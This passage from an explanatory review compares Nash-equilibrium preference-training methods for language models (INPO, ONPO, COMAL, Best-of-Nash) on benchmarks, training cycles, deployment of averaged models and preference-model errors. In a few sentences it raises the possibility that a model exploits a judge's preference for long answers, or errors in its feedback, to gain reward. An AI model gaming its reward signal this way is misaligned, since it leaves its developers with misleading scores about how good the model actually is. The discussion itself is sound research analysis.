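| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.3% | 37.6% | 9.3 |
| Reward model | Arena-Hard | 24.2% | 34.7% | 10.5 |
| Preference model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.5% | 42.6% | 14.1 |
| Preference model | Arena-Hard | 29.6% | 37.8% | 8.2 |

INPO gained about as much with feedback that rules out cyclic preferences as with feedback that allows them. Most of its advantage over DPO must therefore come from something other than handling these cycles, perhaps the form of its training loss.

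The later method, ONPO, raised the AlpacaEval score from INPO's 44.2% to 48.6% on Llama and from 35.3% to 42.8% on Mistral. On Arena-Hard, ONPO was ahead on Mistral and slightly behind on Llama. Zhang and colleagues say these results match their improved bound on the duality gap. But they describe three iterations as typical, and after three updates both the old and new bounds exceed the largest possible gap, so the bounds give no reason to expect either method to win.

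### Whether training runs show cycling

Neural networks cycle, or at least fail to improve steadily, in games designed to have cycles. The simulated robot trained with SAC went round in full circles. Tiapkin and colleagues trained networks on an artificial game with random preferences and measured how far each policy was from the regularized equilibrium. This distance rose and fell during training with all the older methods, including EGPO, Nash-MD and online IPO. Nash Prox finished closest to equilibrium.

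These papers report win rates and benchmark scores for language models and measure duality gaps only in simulations. Most of the language model runs are also very short. INPO used three iterations, with new prompts each time. Since each prompt is a separate game, the model got only one update per game and could move around a cycle only by generalizing from other prompts.

COMAL's experiments are the most informative here because they ran for up to 42 iterations. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 60,000 prompts, going through the set seven times. They measured how often each saved version beat the best versions from seven methods.

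Iterative IPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the original model, improved fastest at first. After one pass through the prompts it fell behind, and its responses rapidly got longer. INPO did better but began to decline after the fifth pass. COMAL, which updated its reference model after the second pass, kept improving until the sixth.

The theory of magnets predicts this order, but there are other explanations. The models saw the same prompts repeatedly, and the researchers suspect that INPO had converged or overfitted. A model that exploits a judge's preference for long answers would also get worse without cycling. When COMAL moved its reference model, it also switched to a setting that makes each update five times more cautious, so either change could explain the later improvement. A stronger test of cycling would be to compare the saved versions head to head. If the model were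 cycling, an old version should beat a newer one that had beaten the versions in between.

COMAL's lead over its closest competitor, the better of two INPO versions, was also tiny. It won 51.3% of comparisons on 805 prompts, less than one standard error above 50%. Its 55.2% win rate against the other version was a clearer result. The same preference model that provided the training feedback judged all these comparisons.

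In the INPO paper's own test, removing the penalty that pulls the model toward the reference model lowered the AlpacaEval score only slightly, from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model and from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model. The drop was larger with the reward model, whose preferences can't form cycles, so the penalty probably helped mainly in ways unrelated to cycles, such as preventing the model from exploiting errors in the feedback.

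### One final model or several

The case for last-iterate guarantees is that developers release one model. Liu and colleagues point out that using an average policy means serving every model in the mixture. They consider this very inefficient and know of nobody who has done it. COMAL's results offer some practical support, as the researchers reported a larger advantage when they compared final versions instead of the best version from each run.

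Zhang and colleagues think the average is more practical than this. They say that with only three iterations, developers could deploy the mixture. Picking one of the three models at random for each response takes no more computation than using a single model. A company that already runs thousands of copies of its model could load each version on a third of its machines. It would have to test three models for safety instead of one, which becomes impractical if the mixture contains hundreds.

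There is little evidence on whether averaging would help, and Munos and colleagues got mixed results from two tests of averaged weights. A common compromise is to choose the best saved version of the model. COMAL did this using a separate set of preference data. This approach only works if a simple score identifies the version that is hardest to beat.

### Errors in the preference model

Converging to the equilibrium is less valuable if the preference model describes the wrong game. Hosseini and colleagues proved that this can limit how well any method performs. Suppose a model can give 64 responses with equal probability. A preference model can be wrong by 33 percentage points on one pair and right on all the others, and its root-mean-square error over random pairs will be only 0.7 points. If that pair decides which response is best, then whatever method is used, the resulting policy may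 lose at least 58% of comparisons to some opponent. The proof assumes only that the method sees the preference model's answers, not real people's, so the limit applies to training as well.

The possible damage grows with the number of responses, because a preference model can be badly wrong about a rare response without raising its typical error. A program for Kuhn poker doesn't have this problem, because it is given the rules and the exact result of every hand. It also gets hundreds of thousands of attempts at each decision, whereas in COMAL's long runs the model generated 35 responses to each prompt and trained on 14 of them.

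Best-of-Nash improves responses. With 64 samples per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on a summarisation dataset. On two broader datasets, it rose from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. Each test used 100 prompts. These gains don't show that the equilibrium calculation was responsible, because choosing the best of many samples would also help without cycles. The method also needs 2,016 comparisons per prompt, which would be expensive for a public chatbot.

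### Preference training in 2026

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, published in September 2026, still describes RLHF and DPO as the standard ways to train on preferences. For RLHF it names PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Neither GRPO with a fixed reward model nor DPO on a fixed dataset has an equilibrium for the policy to cycle around, although GRPO's comparisons can resemble a competition.

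Preference training becomes a game when new responses are judged against the model's own latest responses. This happens in online IPO, and in PPO or GRPO if the reward is a win rate against the current model. It can also happen over several product generations if a company trains each model on preferences between its predecessor's responses.

These papers don't document how the leading laboratories train their models. Outside researchers can use the strongest closed models only through an API, so they can't compare saved versions from a training run or see how strong the penalty was. A laboratory could do both with data it already has. It could also train a new model to beat the final one, which would give a lower bound on how exploitable the final model is.
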